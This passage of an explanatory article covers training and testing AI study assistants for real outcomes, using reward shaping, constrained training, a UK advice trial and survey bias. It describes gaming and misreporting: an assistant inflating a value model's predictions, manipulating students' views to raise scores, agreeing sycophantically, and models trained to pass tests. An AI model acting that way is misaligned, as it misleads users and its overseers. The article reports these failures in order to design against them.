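A more expensive option is a value model, which learns from conversations with known outcomes to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. Developers can turn changes in its prediction into rewards through potential-based reward shaping, a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999:

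r′ = r + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward for a step and r′ is the shaped reward. The state s includes the conversation so far and any other information the system has about the student, and s′ is the state after the step. The potential Φ is a number assigned to each state, in this case the predicted exam mark. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

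Suppose γ is 1, the exam mark is the only original reward, and the potential is zero once the exam is over.

| Step | Predicted mark before | Predicted mark after | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student works from hints | 50 | 56 | 0 | +6 |
| The student copies solutions | 56 | 48 | 0 | −8 |
| The student does a practice paper | 48 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| The student gets 65 in the exam | 60 | 0 (end) | 65 | +5 |

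The assistant now gets a penalty for the copied solutions straight away instead of in January. The shaped rewards add up to 15, the final mark of 65 minus the first prediction of 50, because the predictions in between cancel out. Since the assistant can't change the first prediction, the strategy that earns the most shaped reward is still the one that earns the highest mark.

For the same reason, shaping cannot determine the goal. If the developer replaced the exam mark with the number of months the student keeps paying, the formula would work just as well and would quickly reward replies that retain customers. Anderson and colleagues likewise say that shaping helps with credit assignment, but the developer still has to specify the objective.

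The cancelling also depends on observing the final outcome. Suppose empty praise wrongly raises the value model's prediction by 10. The assistant gains 10 points now and loses them when the real mark comes in. But if the student leaves before the exam and training treats that as the end without resetting the potential to zero, the assistant keeps the 10 points. If enough outcomes are missing, the assistant learns to inflate the value model's predictions.

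### Comparing whole conversations and limiting harm

Developers can also apply the usual preference method to whole conversations, preferring one that led to less regret or greater clarity over one that ended with the user wishing they had seen the problem sooner. Anderson and colleagues note that this avoids having to decide which reply led to the outcome, but they consider it the most expensive option because someone has to collect the outcomes over time. The users compared also need to be similar. If keen students choose coaching and then do well, a naive comparison attributes the effect of their keenness to the coaching.

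A model can learn to raise any of these scores without improving the outcome the score is meant to measure. A model trained on whether people feel clear about a decision might learn to make them certain when they should have doubts. If the provider asks a student in January whether the term went well, the assistant could keep telling the student in December that it did. Planning further ahead does not remove this risk, since it can reward the assistant for changing what the student wants. Developers therefore need some outcomes that the assistant can't improve just by influencing the student's opinion, such as the result of a test the student takes without it.

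Anderson and colleagues also want training to set explicit bounds on failures such as unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging a user to escalate. In constrained training, the developer maximises satisfaction subject to a limit on each type of harm:

maximise average satisfaction, subject to harm rate ≤ limit

A common way to limit harmful replies is to subtract a penalty for each one and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Suppose the limit on unjustified agreement is 2% of replies, and agreeing with a user's mistake scores 0.3 points higher on satisfaction than correcting it. With a fixed penalty of 0.2, agreeing would still score higher. In constrained training, the penalty keeps rising while the rate is above 2%, until correcting the mistake scores higher.

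A limit on average harm stops the developer from accepting more harm in exchange for higher satisfaction. But an average can hide harm to a few vulnerable users, so the developer may need separate limits for different groups. Training also counts only the harm that the grader detects.

### Is interface design enough?

A provider could change the product around the model instead of the model's training, for example by adding a coach mode or a filter. Product changes are quicker to revise and easier to govern than changes to training. Anderson and colleagues list patterns that a product could detect across a conversation, including repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant could then slow down, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode.

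In a large British trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave some versions of GPT-4o instructions that emphasised safety. They also used a separate model to block potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. The instructions did not detectably change how often the chatbot wrote such replies, but only 0.09% of its messages were potentially harmful, so there was little to reduce.

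Product design can therefore catch some rare, recognisable harms. It is less suited to improving thousands of ordinary replies that are each slightly too agreeable or too quick to give the answer. It also does not change the model's training for approval, which Anderson and colleagues expect to undermine added design features.

### A trial that followed people up

Luettgau and colleagues designed their trial mainly to find out what people do with a chatbot's advice and whether it helps them. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to one of eight versions of a conversation about a health, career or relationship problem. The versions varied in whether the instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the chatbot received personal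 information. A ninth group discussed hobbies or interests.

Participants answered questions about mood, sleep, anxiety and other aspects of well-being before the conversation, immediately after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined these answers into a single score. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, with no sign that drop-out differed between groups.

| Outcome | Advice groups compared with hobby group | 95% interval |
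|---|---|---|
| Reported following the chatbot's advice | +16 percentage points (75.6% and 59.5%) | +10 to +22 |
| Well-being straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

People who discussed a personal problem were more likely to act on what the chatbot said, but were no better off weeks later than people who had chatted about a hobby. The intervals are consistent with at most a small lasting benefit or harm relative to the hobby group. Participants were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes.

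Personalisation had a small effect. When the chatbot had information about participants, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Participants who received personalised advice also scored 0.05 points higher on well-being at follow-up than those who received unpersonalised advice, but no higher than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information may have offset some of the negative effect of discussing a problem.

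Among all participants, well-being improved more in those who followed the chatbot's advice than in those who didn't. However, people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much as people in the advice groups who followed advice. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better, or perhaps acting on almost any suggestion helps a little. Without the hobby group, a provider might have misread the improvement as evidence that its advice worked.

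The trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, because every group talked to a chatbot. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Results from a single conversation are also weak evidence about months of use. Even so, the trial measured separately whether people liked the advice, whether they acted on it and whether it did them any good, which a thumbs-up combines into one rating.

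### When the wrong people answer

A high response rate matters because the people who answer a follow-up survey can differ from those who don't. Suppose a provider surveys 1,000 users of an old version of its assistant and 1,000 users of a new one. The new version helps fewer people, and the people it doesn't help are more likely to ignore the survey.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
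| Users who benefited | 600 | 550 |
| Replies from users who benefited | 300 (50%) | 275 (50%) |
| Replies from users who did not | 80 (20%) | 45 (10%) |
| **Share of replies reporting a benefit** | **79%** | **86%** |

The new version is worse but looks 7 points better. Surveying more people would not help, because the same bias would remain.

Bakhshi and colleagues dealt with non-response by giving more weight to answers from the types of people who rarely responded, based on characteristics such as age, region and platform use. This method assumes that, within each type, people who answer are similar to people who don't, which is false here because what the provider is trying to measure is also the reason people don't answer.

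The provider can calculate how wrong the survey might be. The true share of new-version users who benefited is 27.5% if none of the 680 who didn't respond benefited, and 95.5% if all of them did, a range too wide to be useful. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the same calculation gives a range of about 72% to 77% for the share who followed personal advice. Even on the least favourable assumptions about the missing people, the gap between the advice and hobby groups would still be about 10 points.

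### A testing plan

A provider of a study assistant could test it over a school term. Before the first session, students would take a short chemistry test without help, state their goal in their own words and answer a few questions about well-being. The test marks show whether the groups started out alike, and adjusting for them makes the trial more precise. If they have a correlation of 0.7 with final exam marks, the adjustment roughly halves the number of students needed per group, from about 880 to 450.

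The provider would then randomly assign students to the current assistant, the proposed version or a version without personalisation. If schools agree, a fourth group could work without an assistant, to show whether the product helps at all. Every group should answer the same questions at the same times, in case the questions affect how students work. Because classmates share answers, it may be better to assign whole classes, but this would take 2.2 times as many students if each class had 25 students and the correlation between classmates' marks was 0.05.

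The provider should choose one main outcome in advance, so that it can't search the results for a flattering one. For a study assistant, the main outcome should be what students can do without its help.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the first session | Unaided test, stated goal, well-being |
| End of the first week | Satisfaction, share of requests that got a full solution |
| Six weeks | Short unaided test, regret, whether the goal has changed |
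| After the exam | Exam mark, regret, well-being |
| Three months later | Unaided test on the same material, reliance on the assistant |

Anderson and colleagues recommend established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These work well for comparing groups, and the provider doesn't need to link the scores to individual users' accounts.

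The provider should keep students in the trial after they stop using the assistant, and count them in the group they started in. They may have stopped because the assistant didn't help them, or because they no longer needed it. Luettgau and colleagues encouraged people to return by paying at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up. In the five-day Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. This gave every remaining participant the same amount of exposure, but the results covered only people who were willing to keep coming back.

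Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same evaluations after every major model update. A full trial takes months, and the model may have been replaced by then, so providers also need quick tests. They can run these on every update, using fixed conversations in which a student makes a mistake or asks for an answer after requesting hints. They can reserve the full trial for major changes and keep some volunteers on the old version for comparison. Each new trial should check whether the quick tests still predict students' results, because the tests may stop doing so once developers train models to pass them.

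The provider should decide before the trial which results would stop a release. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of good ratings, despite testers' doubts. A provider would face similar pressure to release a study assistant that raised satisfaction but lowered exam marks by two points, because the provider would see the higher satisfaction in the first week and the lower marks only after the exam.
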